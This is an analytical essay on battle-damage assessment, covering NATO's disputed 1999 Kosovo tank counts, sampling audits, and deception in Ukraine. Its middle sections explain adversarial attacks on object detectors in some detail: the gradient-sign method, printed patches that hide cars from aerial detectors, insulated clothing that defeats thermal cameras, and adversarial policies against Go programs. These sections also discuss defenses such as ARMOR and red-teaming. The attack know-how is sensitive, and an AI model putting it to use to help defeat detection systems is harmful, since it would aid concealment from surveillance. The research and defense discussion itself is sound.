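On June 10, the Pentagon published its estimate of the damage to Yugoslav ground forces. Three other sets of figures followed within a year.

| Source | What it counted | Tanks | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
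|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | Wartime estimate of vehicles destroyed | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | Admitted losses | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | Strikes supported by two sources | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | Wrecks found on the ground | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Pentagon and NATO figures for tanks include self-propelled guns. The figures come from Rebecca Grant's *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), which defends NATO's count. Grant had worked as an Air Force consultant on the campaign. Newspaper reports of the wartime estimate ranged from 100 to 120 tanks.

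The Yugoslav figures deserve little trust. General Nebojsa Pavkovic, who released them, put the army's losses at only seven tanks and three personnel carriers, according to The Independent. He also claimed that his side had shot down 47 NATO aircraft.

NATO's September count began with the aircrews' reports. Crews flew about 3,000 strike missions over Kosovo and reported just under 2,000 hits on mobile targets. General Wesley Clark, the American commander of NATO's forces, ordered a review led by an Air Force general, John Corley. Corley's staff of 200 accepted a report only if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite photograph or a statement from a forward air controller. They rejected nearly half of the reports. They recorded vehicle claims within two nautical miles of each other as repeat strikes on the same target.

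The Independent gives the results for the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on the ground | 26 |
| Supported by other sources, no wreck found | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |

The 93 "successful strikes" are the sum of the top two rows. In June the Pentagon had described the vehicles as destroyed, but in September NATO counted cases in which a crew had apparently hit a valid target, so the 93 could include a tank with a broken track.

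The review also cast doubt on some wartime reports. The April 1999 DVIDS military news story *Allied Force Chief Cites Success* credited NATO with destroying six tanks on April 22 alone, but Corley's staff could validate strikes on only 11 tanks in the first 38 days of the campaign.

Newsweek relied on a different group, which Clark had sent to study the effects of NATO's weapons. The group spent weeks searching Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. According to The Independent, it found evidence for only 58 of 744 strikes that NATO had listed as confirmed. The group's count of 14 tanks does not necessarily contradict NATO's count of 26 wrecks, since the other 12 may have been self-propelled guns.

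### Where were the other tanks?

Newsweek accused the Air Force of suppressing the low figures. Grant replied that the magazine had obtained a working draft from only one part of the inquiry. She argued that the team arrived too late to count losses, because it began work in early July and the Yugoslavs had finished withdrawing by June 20. The Yugoslavs had brought in about 100 heavy transporters to carry tanks away. All 26 wrecks left behind were beyond repair, as one would expect if the army had taken the rest home to fix.

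If NATO destroyed or badly damaged all 93 vehicles, the Yugoslavs must have removed 67 of them, or 72%. Armies do recover damaged tanks, and some of the 67 could probably still drive, but the investigators found no drag marks from towing. Yugoslavia's annual arms-control declarations listed 1,025 tanks at the beginning of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. These figures fit a low number of permanent losses better than a high one, but they are weak evidence because the army had a reason to hide its losses and could have replaced or repaired some of them.

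NATO's count could also have been too low. The staff could not confirm 60 of the strikes on tanks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* argues that these probably succeeded too. NATO most likely destroyed at least 26 tanks and self-propelled guns permanently and hit a considerably larger number, some of which the Yugoslavs repaired.

Clark regarded the argument as "bean counting". He thought the bombing had worked because it forced Yugoslav units to stay hidden, and the government eventually accepted NATO's terms. Stephen Aubin, who wrote the magazine's reply to Newsweek, also thought the number of tanks mattered little, because victory had come from a combination of pressures. John Barry, one of the Newsweek reporters, called this "rubbish" in an exchange of letters with Aubin. He wrote that if aircraft were poor at destroying scattered vehicles in difficult country,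 the Air Force should get better at it or avoid such battles.

Barry has the stronger argument here. A government can give in for many reasons, so its surrender doesn't show how well the aircraft performed against tanks. Yugoslav forces were also still able to drive hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of Kosovo during the bombing, even though they were hiding from the aircraft.

### Decoys that spoil the count

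Besides wasting a bomb, a decoy can inflate the count of destroyed targets. If analysts record a destroyed dummy as a real tank, they will underestimate how many tanks the enemy has left. Commanders may then send aircraft elsewhere or start a ground attack too soon.

By September 1999, NATO had removed nine decoys from its tank figures. It had still wasted bombs on them, and during the war they could have inflated its running totals. Across all types of target, Grant reports 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2%.

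That percentage is a minimum, because it includes only the decoys that somebody recognized. Requiring a second source guarded well against crews who imagined a hit, but less well against dummies, since cockpit video of a bomb hitting a convincing wooden tank would support the pilot's report. An inspector on the ground would usually have recognized the dummy.

### Auditing claims with a random sample

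Checking 2,000 claims one by one took NATO's staff nine weeks. An audit of a random sample could give a useful estimate much sooner. Suppose crews claim 1,000 vehicles destroyed. Auditors draw 100 of the claims by lot, visit the sites and find a destroyed vehicle at 30 of them. The calculation is:

confirmed share = 30 / 100 = 0.30

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.09

estimate = 1,000 × 0.30 = 300, with a 95% interval of about 210 to 390

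The interval accounts for chance in which sites were sampled. If auditors repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the number they would have confirmed by visiting all 1,000 sites. Visiting four times as many sites would roughly halve the margin, but even the small sample shows that a claim of 1,000 is badly wrong.

The interval does not allow for missing wrecks. If the enemy removed 40% of the destroyed vehicles before the auditors arrived, only 60% were left to find:

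destroyed share = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50

The true number would then be about 500, well outside the interval of 210 to 390. More visits would narrow the interval but not correct the error. To correct the estimate, the auditors need to know how quickly wrecks disappear, which they could learn by photographing some wrecks immediately after an attack and returning later. The Air Force had faced the same problem when it looked for destroyed trucks in Laos.

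Other mistakes push the estimate up. As in Laos, several claims may refer to the same vehicle. If every destroyed vehicle had produced two claims, the 300 confirmed claims would represent 150 vehicles.

A sample that is not random can be even more misleading. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 claims are near roads and 60% of those are true, while only 20% of the other 750 are true. Each group then contains 150 real kills, 300 in total. If auditors check 100 claims, all near roads, they will confirm about 60 and estimate 600 kills overall. The Independent's reporter had a similar problem in June 1999. He concluded from a 400-mile tour of heavily bombed areas that Pavkovic's loss figures could not be disputed, but the tour could not show what was in the places he didn't visit.

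Newsweek's investigators did not have this problem, since they tried to visit nearly every reported site, but the delay before their visits was a difficulty. NATO could have reduced the delay by choosing a tenth of each day's claims at random and photographing those sites within hours. Over the whole campaign, this would have required about 200 checks and given a margin of error of no more than seven percentage points. Sites under cloud would have had to stay in the sample, marked as unknown, until an aircraft could see them. Replacing them with clear sites would have limited the estimate to attacks in good weather, when crews could see best.

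## Inputs designed to fool trained models, 2013–2026

The dummies in Iraq and Kosovo had to deceive the people who looked at cockpit displays. When software interprets the images, an opponent can try to fool the software. To train a model, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate an answer, until its answers match the labels on thousands of example images. Because nobody writes rules for what a truck looks like, the model may recognize trucks well without relying on the features a person would use.

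An opponent who has a copy of the model, or a similar one, can search for an adversarial example, an input that fools the model but that a person would still read correctly. This method leaves the model unchanged, unlike data poisoning, which corrupts the model's training data.

Most of the research concerns hiding real objects. The camera still records a car clearly, for example, but the software that interprets the image fails to report it. An analyst looking at the same image would see the car, but armed forces use such software largely because they have more images than analysts can examine.

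### Small changes that add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They took images that a network had classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. They succeeded with every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. One network labeled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

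Random noise had much less effect than designed changes. Models still identified half of the handwritten digits correctly when noise made them almost unreadable to people, but identified none correctly after designed changes about one-sixteenth as large.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a model multiplies the brightness x of each pixel by a weight w, adds the results, and reports a truck if the total passes a threshold:

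score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An opponent may change each pixel by at most ε. To lower the score as much as possible, the opponent darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the score in the same direction:

largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

Here m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of pixels. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the average weight is 0.01 and the opponent changes each pixel by 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range, the shift is:

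0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1

Each pixel lowers the score by only about 0.0001, but 10,000 pixels together lower it by about 1, enough for the model to miss a truck that had scored 0.8 above the threshold. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01 if all the weights are equally large, a hundred times less. A model can therefore pass every test with noisy images and still be easy to deceive.

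The same formula gives a certified bound, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The weights in the example add up to 100, so changes smaller than 0.8 / 100 = 0.008 per pixel cannot hide that truck.

Modern networks are not linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. This suggested a fast attack, the gradient-sign method:

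altered image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J measures how wrong the model's answer is, given its weights θ, the image x and the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether brightening each pixel would make the answer more or less wrong. The method ignores the size of each effect and brightens or darkens every pixel by ε, whichever makes the answer more wrong. This takes a single calculation instead of a long search.

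An attack that changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range left handwritten digits easy for people to read, but one network misread 89.4% of them. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

The paper also tested a defense called adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images with their correct labels. This cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the rate between 86% and 90%, as expected from the linear example. But the test used the same kind of attack as the training, so the result does not show how well the model would resist other kinds.

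### Why attacks transfer

An attack designed for one model often works on another. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one model, then tested them on others. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. Images made for one network caused a 20% error rate in a smaller network of the same type, while stronger random noise caused no errors in it. Many altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely separate sets of digits.

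The linear example may explain why an attack designed for one model also works on another. The attack depends on the signs of the weights, and two models that learn the same task from similar data are likely to give most pixels weights of the same sign. If the signs agree on 80% of the pixels and all weights are equally large, the attack keeps 80% − 20% = 60% of its effect on the second model. An opponent could therefore design an attack on a public model and use it against a secret one, though with less certainty.

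Researchers still disagree about whether near-linearity is the cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's behavior changes more often along a straight path through the space of possible images when the path follows a gradient-sign attack than when it follows a random direction. This contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The attack works whatever the cause, so the dispute matters more for designing defenses than for judging the danger.

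### Printed patterns and road signs

An enemy can rarely alter the pixels inside someone else's camera, so physical attacks change an object in the scene instead. Distance, angle, light and the printer's colors then distort the pattern before it reaches the model. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed them with a smartphone. This weakened the attack, and another group found that it lost effect as the angle and distance changed.

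Athalye and colleagues designed patterns that work on average over many simulated views. They 3D-printed a turtle that a model classified as a rifle (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, 2026). In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used the same principle to place stickers on a stop sign so that a model read it as a speed limit sign.

Other researchers stopped trying to make the change hard to see. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous printed pattern that covers a small part of the image. In the linear example, a patch covering 5% of the image has only 500 pixels to work with, but it can change each by up to the full brightness range:

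1 × 0.01 × 500 = 5

In 2019, Thys and colleagues hid people from a YOLO detector by having them hold a printed piece of cardboard. YOLO is a widely used family of programs that find objects in images. The trick didn't work well against the next version of YOLO.

Certified bounds give little protection against patches. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. Its guarantee covers small changes to the whole image, whereas a patch is a large change in one place. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) report that randomized smoothing can require thousands of runs for each video frame, and that ObjectSeeker, a certified defense for object detectors, fails against large or multiple patches.

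### Beating superhuman Go programs

The board game Go can test whether very strong performance protects a system, because an opponent can affect the program's input only by placing stones or passing. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up how KataGo would respond to any position but had no access to KataGo's weights.

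The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

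The second adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It played badly in general and lost to amateurs.

Human experts learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. The research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other programs that the attack defeats, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

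KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to repair the weakness. From December 2022, he had KataGo start about 0.1% of its training games against itself from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The new versions reliably beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against Wu's repair and against their own repair, in which attacker and defender took turns learning for nine rounds.

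| Repair | New attack | Attack's win rate | Attack's computing power, compared with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the ring trick | Slight variation on the ring trick | 92% | 8% |
| Training on examples of the ring trick | New trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring trick with a smaller group inside the ring | 90% | 26% |
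| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring trick with an elongated ring | 81% | Less than 5% |

The repairs had some effect. When the defending programs searched 65,536 positions per move, the best attacks won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo and 42% against the program trained for nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different type of network, in case the original type caused the weakness, but ring attacks beat it too.

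Every repaired program would have passed a test that used only the old attack. The weaknesses appeared when someone trained a new attack against the repaired version, so a defense needs testing by people who know how it works and are trying to break it.

The Go researchers could practice without limit against a copy of their target, which a wartime enemy would rarely be able to do. But Du and colleagues point out that an attacker could have full knowledge of a detector if its owner took it from public software, or if the attacker obtained a copy and reverse-engineered it.

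### Hiding cars from above

In 2021, Du and colleagues carried out one of the first tests of printed patches photographed from the air. They used complete knowledge of a YOLO detector's weights to design two patterns that would hide cars from it. One was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters for the roof, and the other was a set of strips laid on the ground around the car. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 meters up and from a drone at 60 meters.

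For each car, the researchers divided the detector's average score with the pattern by its average score without it. On the street, the ratio was 0.20 to 0.34 for roof patches and 0.43 to 0.75 for ground strips. In a car park, roof patches produced ratios of 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 on three different cars. The detector reported objects that scored at least 0.5. A car that normally scored 0.9 would average 0.18 at a ratio of 0.20, well below the threshold, but at a ratio of 0.75 it would average 0.67 and still be detected.

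When the researchers pasted the patterns into existing photographs of the street, the ground strips worked better than the roof patches, but outdoors they worked worse. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while strips on the ground have to line up with the car. A digital test can therefore rank attacks wrongly as well as overstate their strength.

The outdoor test included sunlight, shade and moving cars, but the researchers only simulated rain, fog and snow. The height also limits how far the results apply to satellites. In a satellite image with 30-centimeter pixels, the whole roof patch would be about four pixels long and three wide.

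Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of the experiment, using a standard accuracy score that penalizes both missed cars and false alarms. A designed roof patch lowered the score from 56% to 6%, and a random pattern in the same place lowered it to 20%. Covering part of the roof accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost, and the design accounted for the other 14. Simulated bad weather with no patch lowered the score to 34%. The paper's outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation.

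Wang, Lau and colleagues used similar street images to test ARMOR, a defense for detectors whose owners have only a few hundred labeled pictures. During training, ARMOR blacks out the background so the model learns from the cars. It also pastes random patterns onto the cars so that a patch alone does not make the model miss them. The table gives the average confidence with which three versions of the detector reported a car.

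| Detector | No patch | Digital patch designed for the public model | Same type of patch, printed and placed on a car | Digital patch designed against this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| With ordinary extra training on local images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| With ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The second row shows that an ordinary test can be misleading. Extra training on local images made the detector better at finding normal cars but gave it almost no protection against an attacker who knew the model. Other defenses, including one that tries to locate and remove patches, averaged between 0.14 and 0.30 against such attackers.

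ARMOR did much better, but the researchers brought its average confidence down to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold of 0.5, by changing how they designed the patch. They printed only patches designed for the public model, so the outdoor results don't cover an attacker who knows about ARMOR. ARMOR also lowered confidence in images with motion blur and no patch, from 0.95 with ordinary training to 0.65.

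### Hiding people from thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record heat radiation, so a printed color pattern has little effect on them. An attacker has to make parts of the target look warmer or cooler. Zhu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, put squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, inside ordinary-looking clothes. The squares appear as dark patches on a thermal camera. The researchers used a computer model of the body and clothing to place the squares so that they would work from every side.

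Against a recent YOLO detector, the clothing succeeded 80% of the time indoors and 77% outdoors. Squares in random positions succeeded 27% and 23% of the time, so most of the effect here came from the design.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built a panel of 24 cells that can change its pattern (*AdvDyn*, 2026). An electrical signal changes how strongly each cell emits heat radiation without changing its temperature. A fixed pattern can fail when the wearer moves from a city street, with its strong outlines, to a background of leaves. Fine patterns also blur with distance because thermal cameras have low resolution.

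The attack succeeded 96% of the time in digital images. In physical tests from various angles and distances, fixed patterns averaged 77%. Switching patterns to suit the background raised the success rate to as much as 92%, but this is a best result, so it isn't directly comparable with the 77% average.

Most infrared attacks are still difficult to use outside an experiment. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that existing methods usually need a new design for each target, and sometimes new or repositioned materials. An attack that works on most individual images may also fail to keep a person hidden over time. If a detector missed a person in 77% of images and each image were independent, the chance of it missing them ten times in a row would be 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. Successive video frames look alike, so the true chance would be higher, but a guard may need only one detection. Woo and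 Lee suggest checking for consistency between frames as a defense for aerial video.

Combining different sensors is another defense, for the same reason that engine detectors and microphones worked well together on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Suppose an attack defeats an ordinary camera and a thermal camera 20% of the time each. Both cameras miss the target only 4% of the time if their failures are independent, but they can both miss it up to 20% of the time if the same conditions defeat both.

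Zhu and colleagues list several physical attacks designed to deceive visible-light and thermal detectors at once, including clothes with films that alter heat radiation. Using two different cameras gives less protection if similar models interpret their images, because attacks can transfer between models. Reporting a target when either camera detects one makes hiding harder, but combines the false alarms of both.

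### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path into a detailed image. It works at night and through cloud, and researchers have trained models to identify vehicles in the images. The evidence that an opponent can deceive these models in the field is weaker than it is for models that use camera images.

*SAIPAS* (2025) studied corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a strong echo back to the radar. The method calculates where to place them around a vehicle so that a trained model misidentifies it, even if the attacker doesn't know the radar's viewing angle. In simulation, with four reflectors and full knowledge of the model, it succeeded 69% of the time across a continuous range of angles.

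Two papers from 2026 are further from battlefield use. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) slightly warps finished radar images to exploit the models' reliance on the ground around a vehicle. An enemy would need access to the image itself. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, designed a patch that weakens part of the image in a way a jammer might reproduce. They call physical use a strong possibility but do not demonstrate it.

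Corner reflectors could make such attacks practical because the reflectors need no power or access to the radar. But a simulation has to predict how echoes bounce between the reflectors, the vehicle and the ground, and small errors in placement may matter. Field trials would be needed to measure that effect.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known military example involved no calculation. Paul Scharre recounts it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), where he credits Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Root had direct knowledge of the work because he managed Squad X, a program to equip infantry squads with AI and robots (DARPA 2019).

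Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats Root's account. Engineers spent six days collecting images of Marines walking to train a system to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree.

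Root had little reason to invent a failure in his own program. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to an early prototype, and that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023). Scharre also cautioned that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023.

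Neither article says when the test took place or what share of people walking normally the system detected. Without that share, it is hard to know how much of the failure was due to the tricks and how much to a poor detector. Eight attempts is also a small sample. A system with a 31% chance of detecting each Marine would miss all eight about one time in twenty, and the two Marines under the box were effectively a single attempt.

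The Marines moved in ways that the training images did not include, without first searching the model for a weakness as the Go researchers had. Training on more varied images would probably have defeated these tricks, but the next group of Marines could have tried something else. Scharre told Task & Purpose that unusual cases will always exist and that an opponent will keep adapting.

### DARPA's field tests

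Researchers have demonstrated most attacks on AI in laboratories, where they have complete control over the data, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The agency started the SABER program to find out how well these attacks work on military systems in realistic conditions. It is forming a red team, a group that plays the enemy, with specialists in physical deception, cyberattacks and other methods.

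The rules address two weaknesses of earlier research. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires teams to consider several sensors rather than just one. The ground vehicle in the tests carries color cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone carries color and thermal cameras. The attackers will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

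AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the plan begins with four months of preparation, followed by four exercises over nine months. The exercises include repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the defense company BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract under DARPA's SABER program (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). According to the article, the armed forces lacked effective ways to assess the vulnerabilities of AI systems already in use. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet.

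## Decoys, false signals and scored kills in Ukraine, 2022–2026

Small drones watch the front in Ukraine almost continuously. Neither army can gather a large force without exposing it to attack (Ruitenberg, 2026, *French Army wants to keep adversaries guessing on see-through battlefield*). Soldiers who can't stay out of sight have turned to deception, most of it simple. Making a dummy launcher or a foam drone takes none of the calculation needed to design an adversarial patch.

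| Deception | What it acts on | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy launchers and disguised wrecks | Drone cameras | A close look, or shots that come from somewhere else |
| Mannequins in trenches | Drone cameras, and possibly software that recognizes people | Lack of movement or body heat |
| Gerbera and Parodiya drones | Air-defense radar | A camera on an interceptor |
| False radio calls | Radio eavesdroppers | A direct view of the place |
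| False satellite signals | Navigation receivers | Disagreement with a drone's other instruments |

Ukraine gives its drone units equipment for hits they can prove with video, so it has to check a very large number of claims from soldiers who benefit when it accepts them.

### Dummies beside real guns

In late 2026, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published footage of a dummy Kozerog, a mobile launcher that reconnaissance drones can identify fairly easily. Defense Express's *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) explains that when a Russian weapon fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for it. They may find the dummy first, because the Russians leave it in view, and overlook the working weapon hidden nearby.

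The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, described a similar case in which Russian troops camouflaged a damaged tank to look like the one that had just fired on Ukrainian positions. The working tank was in a separate shelter under much better camouflage.

Both tricks combine a decoy with concealment and exploit the correct belief that a weapon nearby has fired. The wreck is a real tank, so its shape won't give it away. The brigade could describe only the decoys it had recognized, so its account doesn't show how many others drew fire.

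Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported in November that Russia was also putting mannequins in trenches.

The French army is also interested in such methods, and in September 2026 its 7th Armored Brigade displayed inflatable copies of a Caesar howitzer and a light armored vehicle. General Bruno Baratz, who heads the army's Future Combat Command, told Ruitenberg that the army needed to recreate "a bit of opacity" so that it could gather forces and attack again. He also said that new image analysis comparing several bands of light was starting to reveal what lies under trees. If so, decoys will become more important as concealment gets harder.

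### The radio call at Pokrovsk

On the night of January 5, 2025, Édouard Maurin began his first mission in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk by making a fake radio call. Men from his unit were due to occupy the Homar trench at nearby Kotlyne the next day, but the unit did not know who held it. Knowing that the Russians were listening, Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called the command center for help.

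A Ukrainian drone was hovering overhead, and two minutes later its thermal camera showed two white figures coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person. The three began to patrol and check the trench. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) concludes that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the two soldiers holding the position to investigate, apparently with a prisoner.

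The unit learned from the call that Russian soldiers held the trench and were listening to its radio. The call also drew the soldiers' attention away from the unit's real plan. In later fighting, the unit pretended to hold some positions while it evacuated survivors from others.

Maurin's interpretation is convincing for a single incident, because the drone let the unit see the trench without relying on the radio. The timing makes it unlikely that a routine patrol happened to start at that moment. The story doesn't show how often such calls succeed. Eavesdroppers who catch a few false calls may start to ignore them, and then a call would reveal nothing about who was in a trench.

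Maurin also has a commercial interest in the subject. After his experience in the war, he started Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate the signatures of military units.

An American brigade tried a more elaborate radio deception during an exercise in Germany in early 2025. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes how soldiers from the 10th Mountain Division paired inflatable decoys with transmitters that sent the kind of signal the opposing force was looking for. An opponent who picked up the signal and sent a drone to check would have seen an object that seemed to confirm it.

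Deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles and aircraft in the U.S. Army's new concept of operations, according to *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026). Baratz also mentioned simulated command posts that would deceive an enemy searching for radio emissions.

Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* reports that Ukrainian brigades, and even single air-defense batteries, often run their own decoys. American Patriot air-defense units have no decoys of their own, and the authority to use them rests several levels higher, so a battery may not get decoys until the enemy has already found it.

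### Foam drones that look like armed ones

In September 2022, Russia began attacking Ukraine with the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes when it hits its target. Since 2024, it has sent unarmed decoys along with the armed drones, including the Gerbera, made of foam, and the Parodiya, made of wood. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves and reflects them back toward the radar, so the small decoy looks like a Shahed on the screen. Ukrinform's *«Шахед», «Гербера» і «Пародія»* (2026) describes the decoys' purpose as overloading Ukraine's air defenses.

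In October 2026, Maurin cited media reports that decoys made up 50% of the drones launched at Ukraine. He also linked to an earlier statement by Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, who put the share at about 40%. Both figures could be right, because the mix can change from one attack to the next.

Ukraine's published totals can count decoys as strike drones. The air force reported 433 "strike drones" for the night before November 1, 2026, but this number included Gerberas and Parodiyas, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026). By morning, air defenses had shot down 371 of the 433, and more than 40 were still in the air.

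A high shoot-down rate is therefore hard to interpret. *Over 57,000 targets destroyed* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers put the rate for the spring of 2026 at 88–90%. Suppose Russia sends 100 drones, 40 of them decoys, and the defenders shoot down 88. If the 12 that get through are all armed, the defenders stopped 48 of the 60 armed drones, or 80%. If all 12 are decoys, they stopped every armed drone. The rate would also fall if crews recognized decoys and let them pass, even though this would improve the country's defense.

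Russia has since made it riskier to let a Gerbera pass. *Built as a cheap Shahed lookalike, Russia's Gerbera now flies* (Zoria, 2026) describes a larger version with a 10-kilogram warhead and a bag of incendiary mixture. In a November analysis, Ukrainian military intelligence put this Gerbera-2's warhead at 25 kilograms and its range at 1,200 kilometers. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) adds that it has a rear-facing camera to spot approaching interceptors.

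### What a decoy costs the defender

Maurin puts the price of the Russian decoys below $10,000. A Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars, while the Sting, a Ukrainian drone that hunts other drones, costs $2,500. A simple ratio compares what the two sides spend:

exchange ratio = interceptors used per decoy × price of an interceptor / price of a decoy

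A defender who fires one $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker. A defender who uses two Stings at $2,500 each spends $5,000, half as much as the attacker. The table applies these prices to a wave of 100 drones that includes 40 decoys, assuming the defender attacks all of them.

| | One missile per drone | Two Stings per drone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of attacking all 100 drones | $50 million | $500,000 |
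| Amount spent on the 40 decoys | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Russia's cost for the 40 decoys | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The defender would break even if it used four Sting interceptors per decoy. The Sting's cost advantage would be smaller if decoys cost much less than $10,000, and the calculation leaves out the cost of radars and crews.

Cheap interceptors also make it easier to decide whether to shoot at a Gerbera that may be armed. If an armed one would cause $100,000 of damage, using $5,000 worth of Stings is worthwhile when more than 5% of Gerberas carry warheads. Firing a $500,000 missile to prevent that damage would not be worthwhile even if the drone were certainly armed.

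But a low price doesn't give the defenders more time. Suppose they have enough crews to attack only 60 of the 100 drones before the wave passes, and they can't tell armed drones from decoys. On average, they will attack 24 decoys and 36 armed drones, so 24 armed drones will get through even if no interceptor misses. Without the decoys, the same crews could have stopped all 60 armed drones.

Faster drones also weaken the advantage. In October 2026, according to Ihnat, Russia launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 with propellers. Some of the jet drones reach 600 kilometers per hour. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave* that air defenses had stopped a smaller share of jet drones than of other drones three nights in a row. If jet drones force the defenders back to expensive missiles, shooting down a decoy that looks like one will again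 cost the defenders more than the decoy cost the attackers.

Ukraine uses the same method against Russia. Maurin says that it makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defenses.

### False satellite signals

A drone that flies to fixed coordinates must track its own position, so a defender may be able to divert it by spoofing its satellite navigation. If false signals make the receiver report a position 5 kilometers east of the true one, the autopilot steers west to compensate. The drone then comes down 5 kilometers west of its target, although its guidance system has registered no fault.

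Spoofing satellite navigation is harder than jamming it. A sudden jump in position may alert the autopilot, so the transmitter may have to match the genuine signals first and then shift the position gradually. The drone can compare the result with its inertial sensors, which track its movements, although their errors grow with time. It may also compare the ground below with stored images. With each check, the defender has another source of information to falsify.

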